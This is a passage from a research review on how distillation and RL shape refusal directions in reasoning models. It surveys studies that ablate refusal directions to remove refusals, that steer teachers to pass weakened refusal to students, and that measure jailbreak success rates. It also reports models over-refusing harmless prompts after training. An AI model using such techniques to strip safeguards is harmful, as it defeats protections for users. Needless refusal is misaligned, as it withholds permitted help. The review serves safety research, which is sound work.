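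Tang and colleagues got a different result when students learned from a teacher's probabilities for each next token, on text the students had written themselves. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. The smaller Qwen3 models were trained partly in this way, so hidden transfer is more plausible for Qwen3-8B than for R1's students, which were trained only on its text. However, much of the effect came from the probabilities of animal names. In a related experiment, the effect fell sharply when the training ignored those words.

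Researchers also dispute whether the channel matters in ordinary training. Most experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, and largely disappears when the system prompt at testing differs from the one in training. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. R1's students more likely learned to refuse from visible refusals in the training text than from hidden traits.

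### Why a teacher's vector can't be compared with a student's

Computing the cosine between R1's refusal direction and a student's cannot settle the question, because the cosine requires two vectors with the same coordinates. For example, an activation has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, as König and colleagues note, so the dot product of activations from the two models is undefined.

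Even if refusal directions from two separately pretrained models have equal lengths, neither a low nor a high cosine between them shows whether the models refuse in similar ways. Rotating a network's activation space, and adjusting the weights so that every layer reads and writes in the rotated coordinates, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can turn a refusal direction of (2, 0) into (0, 2). The cosine between these two directions is 0, even though they do exactly the same job.

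Blank and colleagues saw signs of this when they steered models along directions for various traits. Steering OLMo-3-7B-Instruct along its own direction for a trait made it better at predicting text it had written with that trait, but worse at predicting number sequences written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same trait. Steering helped in every setting between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share much of their training.

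When two models' activation spaces don't share coordinates, researchers can fit a map from one space to the other, but the result then depends on the map. They can also compare how each model arranges a set of prompts relative to one another, which doesn't require shared coordinates.

### The case that RL forms new refusal geometry

Some RL training, including that of R1 and gpt-oss, rewards safe answers directly. Because this reward depends on what the model writes, training can strengthen any internal mechanism that produces safe answers, whether inherited or new. It may also move the decision to refuse into the chain of thought, if the model earns more reward by working through a policy there. The activations just before the reply may then matter less than they did in the parent model.

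Small changes can also add up over a long RL run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL changes more of a model's weights as training goes on, and that the directions of these changes differ more between RL runs than between supervised runs. Two RL-trained models with the same parent might therefore end up with different refusal geometries.

This argument is based on how RL works, not on measurements of a refusal direction before and after training with a safety reward. One limitation of RL supports the opposite conclusion, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. If a model refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing a refusal. If it refuses 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.16%, so almost every group has no refusal to reward. The first refusals that RL strengthens must therefore come from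 mechanisms the model already has, and any new mechanisms would have to develop from these.

### The case that RL changes a model less than imitation

RL of this kind is on-policy, which means that the model trains on its own current answers. Imitating a teacher is off-policy, because someone else wrote the text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training stays closer to the original model. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions, q and p, give to each answer y:

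KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in a short style 30% of the time, and correctly in a long style 10% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives a new model that uses the short style 75% of the time and the long style 25%. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. A model that imitates a teacher who always writes in the long style is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward finds the perfectly accurate model with the lowest divergence from the starting point, under idealized conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

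In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for supervised training and RL. For mathematics, the supervised models learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which is a small-scale form of distillation. The RL models received only a reward for success. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models' scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and coding barely changed, while the supervised models' scores fell much more.

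The KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Forgetting depended on whose answers the model trained on. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL did, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers did about as badly as plain imitation.

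The result closest to refusal geometry comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original and fine-tuned models and compared which paragraphs had similar activations in each. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities matches the original model's, RL models scored 0.94 and supervised ones 0.56. This supports the view that RL preserves more of a model's geometry, but the paragraphs weren't harmful requests. The measure also ignores rotation, so a score of 0.94 does not guarantee that any particular direction still points the same way.

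Forgetting also depends on the source of the imitated text. In the small image experiment, a model that imitated an RL-trained version of itself retained as much as the RL model did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used text written by Qwen3-32B to train Qwen3-14B-Base and a Gemma model, and the Gemma model forgot across a much wider range of tests than the Qwen model. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests this happens because imitated text contains tokens to which the student had confidently assigned low probability, and learning them requires large changes to the weights. Ignoring those tokens almost eliminated forgetting.

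If this is right, the same 800,000 examples should have disturbed R1 less than its students, because much of the reasoning in them came from a model closely related to R1's base model but unrelated to Qwen and Llama, the students' base models.

### Small changes to many weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of released checkpoints from before and after training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged (86% for R1-Zero), while supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Here too, the training text mattered more than the algorithm, since supervised training on answers close to the model's own left up to 91% of the weights unchanged.

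These figures partly reflect rounding. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that a small update can round to nothing. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in a more precise format, performance was the same but no weights stayed unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted with a method suited to bfloat16 and still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. RL updates are therefore small, but they aren't confined to a fixed part of the network.

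Small updates also don't guarantee a stable refusal direction, because they could still rotate it. The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero is about 94 billion weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates span almost every direction available to them.

### Challenges from 2026

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, and RL still caused serious forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how much the model changes on old tasks, and that divergence on the new task matches this change only if the tasks are similar. Even if a model trained on mathematics stays close to its parent on mathematics problems, we therefore learn little about whether it will still refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

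Other studies support the advantage of RL but not the KL explanation. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used for science questions. After two passes through the data, the RL model still used 72.5% of them and the supervised model 59.0%, even though the RL model's outputs had diverged more from the original model's. However, the RL model was trained from the supervised one, so the experiment doesn't compare two methods applied separately to the same parent. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared a supervised model with one distilled on its own text. The two drifted by almost the same amount, but the supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the self-distilled model 95%.

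*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows mathematically that a student model trained on its own text can still drift further than it would under RL if a teacher's probabilities set the target for every token. The paper studies a model that acts as its own teacher, but the same reasoning would apply to the smaller Qwen3 models, so they wouldn't necessarily get the benefit that *RL's Razor* predicts for RL.

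### Rival predictions

The two cases predict different results when one copy of a base model is distilled and another is trained with RL to the same accuracy. If reward forms new geometry, the distilled copy should stay closer to the base model's refusal direction, whereas the RL copy should stay closer if on-policy training preserves the existing geometry. The second outcome seems more likely when the reward covers only mathematics and code, since it then doesn't act on refusal directly. With a long safety stage, the theory doesn't favor either outcome.

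| Hypothesis | Cosine with parent's direction | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining built the geometry and later training kept it | High | Works | Works | Parent's vector has no effect in the reasoning model |
| Imitated refusals attached to an existing sense of harm | High for harm, lower for refusal | Works at least partly | Weak | Removing refusals from the training text changes nothing |
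| Imitated text built a new geometry | Low | Fails | Fails | Parent's vector still controls refusal |
| A hidden trait passed from the teacher | Varies; the change matches the teacher's vector if both share a base | Teacher's vector works | Student's vector works in the teacher | Teachers with and without the trait produce the same student |
| RL formed new directions | Falls during RL | Weakens | Weak | Cosine and transfer stay high throughout RL |
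| RL reused old directions | Stays high, and higher than after imitation | Works | Works | Imitation from the same parent preserves the direction better |

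## Experiments that hold the base model fixed

To test these predictions, researchers need to compare a model with the model it was trained from, or compare several models trained in different ways from the same parent. They have run a handful of such experiments, mostly on chat models. The results show fairly clearly how ordinary post-training affects a refusal direction, but much less clearly how distillation and RL affect it.

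### Refusal before chat training

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before post-training, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. In 2024, an interpretability team tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat model built from each. The team gave every model the same 100 harmful requests and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

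The team then computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding a direction to a base model's activations made the model refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its chat model. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. The simplest reading is that chat training in these two families strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

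LLaMA 1 was an exception. It refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Adding its own refusal direction often led it to say that it did not understand the request or could not do the task, and ablating that direction did not stop it from refusing. In Vicuna, the chat model built from LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but ablating LLaMA 1's direction did not.

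One possible reason is that Meta collected LLaMA 1's training data before the release of ChatGPT, while the training data of the other two base models probably included many of ChatGPT's refusals from the web. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and three families are too few to separate the two explanations. A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, another model with older training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format and all of them after an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant.

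The models that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make its distilled models are all newer than ChatGPT, and the Qwen team has said it mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining. These starting models, including the five that were not chat models, therefore probably had some refusal mechanism before DeepSeek trained them.

### From Llama-3.1-8B to its chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a base model's refusal direction often does not work in the chat model trained from it. They extracted directions from Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a third model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from the same base on its Tulu 3 instruction data. They then ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table shows how often the two chat models refused.

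| Direction taken from | Instruct, harmful requests, after ablation | Instruct, harmless requests, after addition | Tulu, harmful requests, after ablation | Tulu, harmless requests, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Instruct | 1% | 100% | — | — |
| Tulu | 36% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| Base | 95% | 8% | 99% | 85% |

Ablating the base model's refusal direction left the Instruct model refusing 95% of harmful requests, while ablating the Instruct model's own direction left it refusing 1%. The cosine similarity between the base direction and either chat direction was also very low. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that transfer from the base model to post-trained models is limited.

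They treat the Tulu model as an intermediate stage, and suggest that the DPO in Instruct's training made Instruct harder to push toward refusal. But Meta did not build Instruct from the Tulu model. Both were trained from the same base model, so Instruct cannot have inherited the Tulu model's refusal vector, yet ablating that vector cut Instruct's refusal rate from 98% to 36%. The same ablation lowered refusal by only 20 points in the Tulu model itself, against 62 in Instruct, perhaps because the Tulu model has other ways of producing refusals. How well ablation works evidently depends on the model as much as on the vector.

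The failure of the base direction is also hard to interpret, because this direction had little effect on refusal even in the base model, where ablating it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. The selected directions also came from different token positions: the fourth-to-last token of the prompt for the base model, the second-to-last for Tulu and the last for Instruct. This difference may explain part of the low cosine similarity.

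Du and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where the base and chat directions came from the same layer and position. Ablating the base direction in Gemma's chat model lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%, so a mismatch of positions cannot be the whole explanation. In Qwen's chat model, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% achieved with the chat model's own direction. They call this transfer unsuccessful too, which is fair only for addition. Adding the base direction made the model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the chat direction. Forward transfer therefore failed in Llama and Gemma, while in Qwen it worked for ablation but not for addition.

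### Why transfer can work in only one direction

A simplified example shows how a chat direction can work in the base model even when the base direction fails in the chat model. Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first measures dangerous subject matter, and the second triggers a refusal whenever it exceeds 2. Suppose also that harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models, while harmful requests average (3, 0.5) in the base model and (1, 4) in the chat model. Because the harmless average is zero, the harmful averages are also the two models' refusal directions, and their cosine similarity is 0.40.

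Adding the chat direction to the base model raises the second coordinate by 4, and the base model refuses. Adding the base direction to the chat model raises it by only 0.5, which is too little to make it refuse. Ablating the base direction from the chat model's harmful average leaves that average at (−0.62, 3.73), so the chat model still refuses. The base direction mostly captures the subject matter of harmful requests, because the base model seldom refuses them.

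In this example, the base model already had the coordinate that triggers refusal, and chat training taught it to use that coordinate when a request is harmful. The chat model can therefore inherit much from the base model even when forward transfer fails. We would expect the reverse pattern if the base model represented harm but had no means of refusing.

A large enough vector might produce backward transfer simply by making words like "I cannot" more likely, since both models can write those words. The ablation results in Qwen and Gemma are better evidence than the addition results because they show that the base models' own refusals depended on the direction. One successful backward test would therefore not be enough to show that a distilled student kept its parent's geometry. The student's vector might work in the parent even if training had changed how the student arrives at a refusal.

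### The truthfulness direction as a control

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China". This one persisted through post-training. They trained probes on the base model's activations and used them to classify activations from Instruct. Across six sets of statements, these probes were between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on Instruct itself. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction flipped Instruct's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding Instruct's own direction did.

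The transfer of the truthfulness direction shows that much of the activation space is still aligned with the base model's after post-training. If post-training had rotated the whole space, every transferred vector would fail. The poor transfer of the refusal direction therefore reflects something about refusal in particular.

The two tests differ in difficulty, though. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a base model can judge statements much as a chat model does, and the researchers used the same layer and position for both models. But the base model Llama-3.1-8B refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, so its refusal direction comes from a model that usually doesn't refuse them.

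Du and colleagues found yet another pattern for factual knowledge. Activations that carry a fact almost always worked when copied from the base model into the chat models, but often failed when copied in the opposite direction. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model cannot use. There is therefore no general rule about which direction of transfer post-training preserves.

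### Following refusal through later stages

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines an OLMo chat model at each stage between the base model and the finished one. The model's developers released a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after RL with rewards that a program can check. The direction computed from the base model could not be used to remove refusals. The model had a working refusal direction by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the direction in every later checkpoint stayed closely aligned with the final model's.

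This is a rare measurement of a refusal direction before and after an RL stage, and RL seems to have barely changed the direction. That fits the view that RL reuses existing directions. But the result comes from a chat model that already refused reliably when RL began. A reasoning model trained with RL for far longer, or from a base model that rarely refuses, could behave differently. The released stages also differ in data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

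Ablating the refusal direction removed far fewer refusals after supervised training than after DPO, even though the directions at the two stages were nearly parallel by cosine similarity.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether training restores refusal after it has been ablated by editing the model's weights. Supervised training largely restored it, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. The weight edit was not reversed, which suggests that the model learned another way to refuse. RL with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores did not restore refusal. An ablated model rarely refuses, so RL had few refusals to reinforce, whereas the supervised data included examples of refusal. The two runs differed in data as well as method, and the researchers do not formally compare them.

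Parent models that behave alike can respond differently to the same training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers gave six branches of one model different data at the end of pretraining, and then identical supervised training and DPO. After the supervised stage, no branch differed significantly in refusal from the one that had seen safety data. Differences emerged during DPO, and the safety branch refused harmful requests most consistently. This is a reason for caution in studies of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that use Qwen2.5-7B in place of its mathematical parent, because late pretraining can leave differences that appear only after further training.

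### Three ways of teaching a base to refuse

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning text, reported in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three copies each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, adjusting all the weights. They trained one copy of each model on ordinary example answers (SFT) and another on answers preceded by a chain of thought explaining why the request was safe or harmful, which they call reasoning-augmented SFT.

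They trained the last copy with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses pairs of answers. ORPO trains the model to imitate the better answer and adds a penalty that shrinks as the odds of that answer, P / (1 − P), rise relative to those of the worse one. Like DPO, it uses a fixed dataset, so the model never trains on answers it has just written.

The two supervised versions used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety questions and answers. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different dataset of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the models on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful prompts that include disguised requests, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

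| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
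| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against attacks in every model. Reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT than on WildJailbreak, and it always produced fewer needless refusals than plain SFT.

The comparison used refusal directions computed at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three kinds of training moved the direction away from the starting model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-trained direction. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. Differences between the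 prompt sets can't easily explain this pattern, because SFT shared its prompts with the reasoning version and not with ORPO.

Sampling error can't explain much of it either. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from random subsets of the prompts, and the new directions usually had cosines above 0.9 with the originals. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, however, the cosines fell to between 0.7 and 0.8.

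The reasoning-trained direction also had a different profile across layers. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to activation size, peaked in a band of layers after SFT and ORPO (layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama). After training with reasoning, the gap grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

One explanation is that refusal in the reasoning-trained models is determined later, during the chain of thought. If the researchers took activations at the end of the prompt, as is usual, they might have recorded the outlier's activations too early. Llama provides some evidence against this, because in the sample outputs its reasoning-trained version often refused blatantly harmful requests without writing any chain of thought, yet its direction was the outlier.

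Steering gave mixed results. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma's reasoning-trained version lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering Qwen's reasoning-trained version at the same strength lowered it only from 32.4% to 30.8%. In Qwen's plain SFT version, attack success fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test also fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. The direction extracted from Qwen's reasoning-trained version therefore separates the prompts but gives little control over refusal. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the direction from one version in another, so the evidence for a distinct geometry comes from cosine similarities and from which components affect refusal.

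### How far this carries over to reasoning models

The result is suggestive for distilled reasoning models because it shows that training on reasoning text can change a refusal direction more than training on preferences does. But GPT-4o wrote these chains of thought to judge whether requests were harmful, while DeepSeek's students learned mostly from solutions to problems in mathematics, code and similar subjects. Training on arguments about harm would more obviously change how a model represents refusal than training on algebra would. Separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of safety arguments would require training another copy on mathematical reasoning plus the plain refusals.

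The experiment also doesn't include the kind of RL that produced R1-Zero. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that train a model on answers it generates during training, because the data would then change and no longer match across conditions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the RL half of the comparison untested.

It is also unclear which model the Qwen models were trained from. Nguyen and colleagues say they started from base models, but they also call Qwen3-8B a reasoning model and describe switching its thinking mode on and off. The released Qwen3-8B is a distilled reasoning model. Before any safety training, their Qwen model refused 17.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma, as one might expect if it had already learned to behave like an assistant. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore more reliable evidence about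 what happens to a pretrained base model.

### Distillation from teachers with weakened refusal

König and colleagues varied the teacher's refusal and kept everything else fixed. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as teachers, and a fresh copy of each teacher as its student. This is how the experiment worked:

1. They computed the teacher's refusal direction and subtracted it from the activations at five strengths while the teacher wrote answers.
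2. The teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, both with and without this steering. The researchers discarded garbled answers and kept only prompts with a usable answer in both conditions.
3. They trained one student on the answers from each condition, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.
4. They gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge how often each one complied.

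The transfer ratio τ is the rise in the student's compliance rate S divided by the rise in the teacher's compliance rate T, where α is the steering strength and 0 means no steering:

τ = (S_α − S₀) / (T_α − T₀)

At the strongest setting, steering raised the Qwen teacher's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 92%. The student trained on the steered answers complied with 60%, and the control student with 6%. The ratio of the student's increase over the control to the teacher's increase is therefore 54/88, or 0.61. At weaker settings the ratio fell to 0.44, 0.35 and 0.32. At the weakest, the teacher's compliance hardly changed, so the ratio means little.

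Llama 2 behaved differently. When steering had raised the teacher's compliance to 45%, the student still complied with only 5% of requests, a ratio of 0.07. With a teacher at 94%, the student's compliance rose to 25% and the ratio to 0.25. The highest Llama ratio, 0.32, is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's outputs had become incoherent.

König and colleagues interpret this as subliminal learning, but the teacher's answers may have carried visible clues. The researchers filtered out garbled text but not differences in tone, and a teacher less inclined to refuse may add fewer warnings or agree more eagerly even when the request is harmless. They also did not run a control that steered the teacher along a random direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in general. LoRA may also have exaggerated the effect.

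The inheritance experiments lack a measurement of the student's own refusal direction. The students started with the same refusal geometry as their teachers, and training made them refuse less. Training may have shrunk the activation along the old direction, rotated the direction, or left it intact and weakened something downstream. Each would give the same compliance rate. Comparing the activations of treated and control students would distinguish these possibilities. Because the students all start from the same weights, even a plain cosine similarity between their refusal directions would be meaningful.

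### Distillation and RL from one parent

The study closest to a direct comparison of distillation and RL measures behavior. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with RL on mathematics problems. They compared it with OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other teams had built from the same parent by supervised training on reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 reportedly wrote the traces for both, which would make them distilled models.

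On 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the parent gave harmful replies to 9.9%, the RL model to 15.7%, OpenThinker to 27.5% and s1.1 to 50.3%. On a separate set of 100 harmful questions, the figures were 10%, 12%, 33% and 45%, in the same order. Imitating reasoning traces reduced the parent's safety more than RL did.

Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that RL with checkable rewards does not reduce safety at all. The rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 points when averaged over all their RL models and test sets. But that average includes two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with a harmful-reply rate of 62.6% on BeaverTails, so they had plenty of room to improve. The BeaverTails rate rose in the other four RL models, slightly in some and by 5.8 points in the 32B model, well outside the reported margin of error.

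They support the conclusion with a proof. Suppose that every answer follows one of several reasoning paths, and that each path has a fixed chance g of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. RL with a penalty for diverging from the parent then changes the probability p of each path to

p* = p · exp(g/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correctness and safety are independent across paths, this reweighting favors correct paths without favoring safe or unsafe ones, and average safety stays the same. The weak point is that the proof treats the best response to each prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights handle algebra and bomb recipes, so training on the first can change the answers to the second.

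The behavioral comparison has other limits. The supervised models came from different teams, used different data, and were not matched to the RL model in mathematical ability. Cho and colleagues also replaced each model's usual chat format with a bare prompt telling the model to think step by step, and that prompt may itself have weakened refusal. The parent was a chat model, so the result is more relevant to DeepSeek's 70B Llama student than to the other five.

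Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, also found that supervised training on reasoning traces changed behavior the most. Toxic output under a neutral system prompt rose from 17.7% in the chat models to 41.9% after supervised training and 31.4% after RL. The supervised models also refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% before, so "less safe" is too simple a description of the change. The researchers compared each reasoning model with a matching chat model, but averaged over different models for each training method, so the gap between methods partly reflects which models were in each group.

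Two further studies show that it is practical to apply both supervised training and RL to the same starting model. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for safety with supervised examples and with RL. They tested how safely the resulting models answered, but not how the models represented refusal. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) covers an unrelated problem, the tendency of models to slip into other languages, but has a better design. Its researchers trained the same base models by both methods, then picked checkpoints with nearly equal scores so that differences in ability would not be mistaken for effects of the training method. Results from Rojas Nunez and colleagues support such matching. They found that supervised training and RL disrupted the original attention heads about equally while scores on the new task were low, and that a difference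 appeared only as scores rose.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same base model separately with distillation and with RL, then compares the resulting refusal directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may help explain why R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b refuse in different ways, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this.

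Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 RL-Zero could be used for a test, since they share a 7B base and their developers have released both. However, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% across the RL-Zero versions, depending on which tasks the developers had rewarded. A cleaner experiment would be to train new copies of one base on the same problems, some by distillation and some by RL, match their scores, and try each copy's refusal direction in the others and in the base. At least two distilled copies should have different random seeds, to measure how much their directions differ when the method is the same. The experiment would also need a copy trained to imitate its own correct answers. If that copy kept the base model's direction as well as the RL copies did, the source of the training text would matter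 more than the use of rewards.

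## Interventions on released reasoning models

Without a controlled comparison, most evidence about refusal inside reasoning models comes from interventions on released models. Researchers change a model's chain of thought or activations and check whether it still refuses. This can show that an activation direction controls refusal in a model. It reveals much less about where the direction came from, because researchers usually extract a new direction from each model instead of testing the parent model's direction.

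*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi et al., 2025, revised 2026) is the broadest of these studies. The abstract of the first version, titled *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, covers only R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The revision adds two more distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and the RL-trained gpt-oss-20b.

### How much the chain of thought matters

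If a model's refusal or compliance is fixed before its chain of thought begins, different chains of thought for the same prompt should lead to the same outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts from public test sets. Each model generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt.

A judge model scored every answer with StrongREJECT's grading rules:

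score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is 1 if the answer declines the request and 0 otherwise. The other two ratings also run from 0 to 1. A refusal gets an overall score of 0, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer gets 1. The judge saw only the prompt and the final answer. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b as the judge to save money. It was also one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers as well as those of the other three. Its scores were close to GPT-4o-mini's on a sample of 200 answers.

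They then compared the standard deviation across all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across only the answers that follow the same chain of thought. If every answer after one chain of thought scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the first standard deviation is 0.5 and the second is 0.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, chain of thought fixed |
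|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought halved the variation in the two R1 students and cut it by 93% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of this reduction comes from how the variation is calculated, and would appear even if the chain of thought had no influence. Suppose 25 answers are split into five groups of five, and one answer scores 1 while the rest score 0. The standard deviation of all 25 is 0.20. It is 0.40 in the group containing the 1 and 0 in the other four groups, so the average within groups is 0.08.

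Individual prompts give better evidence. For one prompt, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced five chains of thought, and the ten answers after each chain all received the same score, which was 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 across the five chains. Chance grouping could not produce that pattern. The drop in gpt-oss-20b is also larger than the stray-answer effect would explain. But gpt-oss-20b refused so consistently that most prompts provide little evidence about when it decides. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide in its chain of thought and still reach the same conclusion every time.

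### Early and gradual decisions

To find where the chain of thought settles the outcome, the researchers sampled 32 prompts each for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b from those where the chain of thought clearly determined the outcome. They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. Once the ten continuations agree, the text before the cut has settled the outcome.

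In the Llama student, disagreement fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b it fell gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason, since a student that imitates reasoning could produce text that looks like deliberation without deliberating.

This comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the researchers say they can't attribute the contrast to training because the models also differ in size (8 billion parameters against 20 billion). Deliberative alignment, the explicit safety training used for gpt-oss-20b, could also spread a decision over several sentences, whether or not RL contributed.

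The prompts differed too, because each model was tested on prompts for which its own outcomes varied. In the published examples, the Llama student's prompts are requests for help with fraud and disinformation. Those for gpt-oss-20b are more borderline, such as a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal, and may therefore take longer to assess. The analysis also measures position as a fraction of the chain of thought, so a decision made after three sentences counts as earlier in a long chain than in a short one.

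### The same openings in two R1 students

The Llama student's early decisions led Yamaguchi and colleagues to take opening sentences from its chains of thought and have the model continue 15 times from each.

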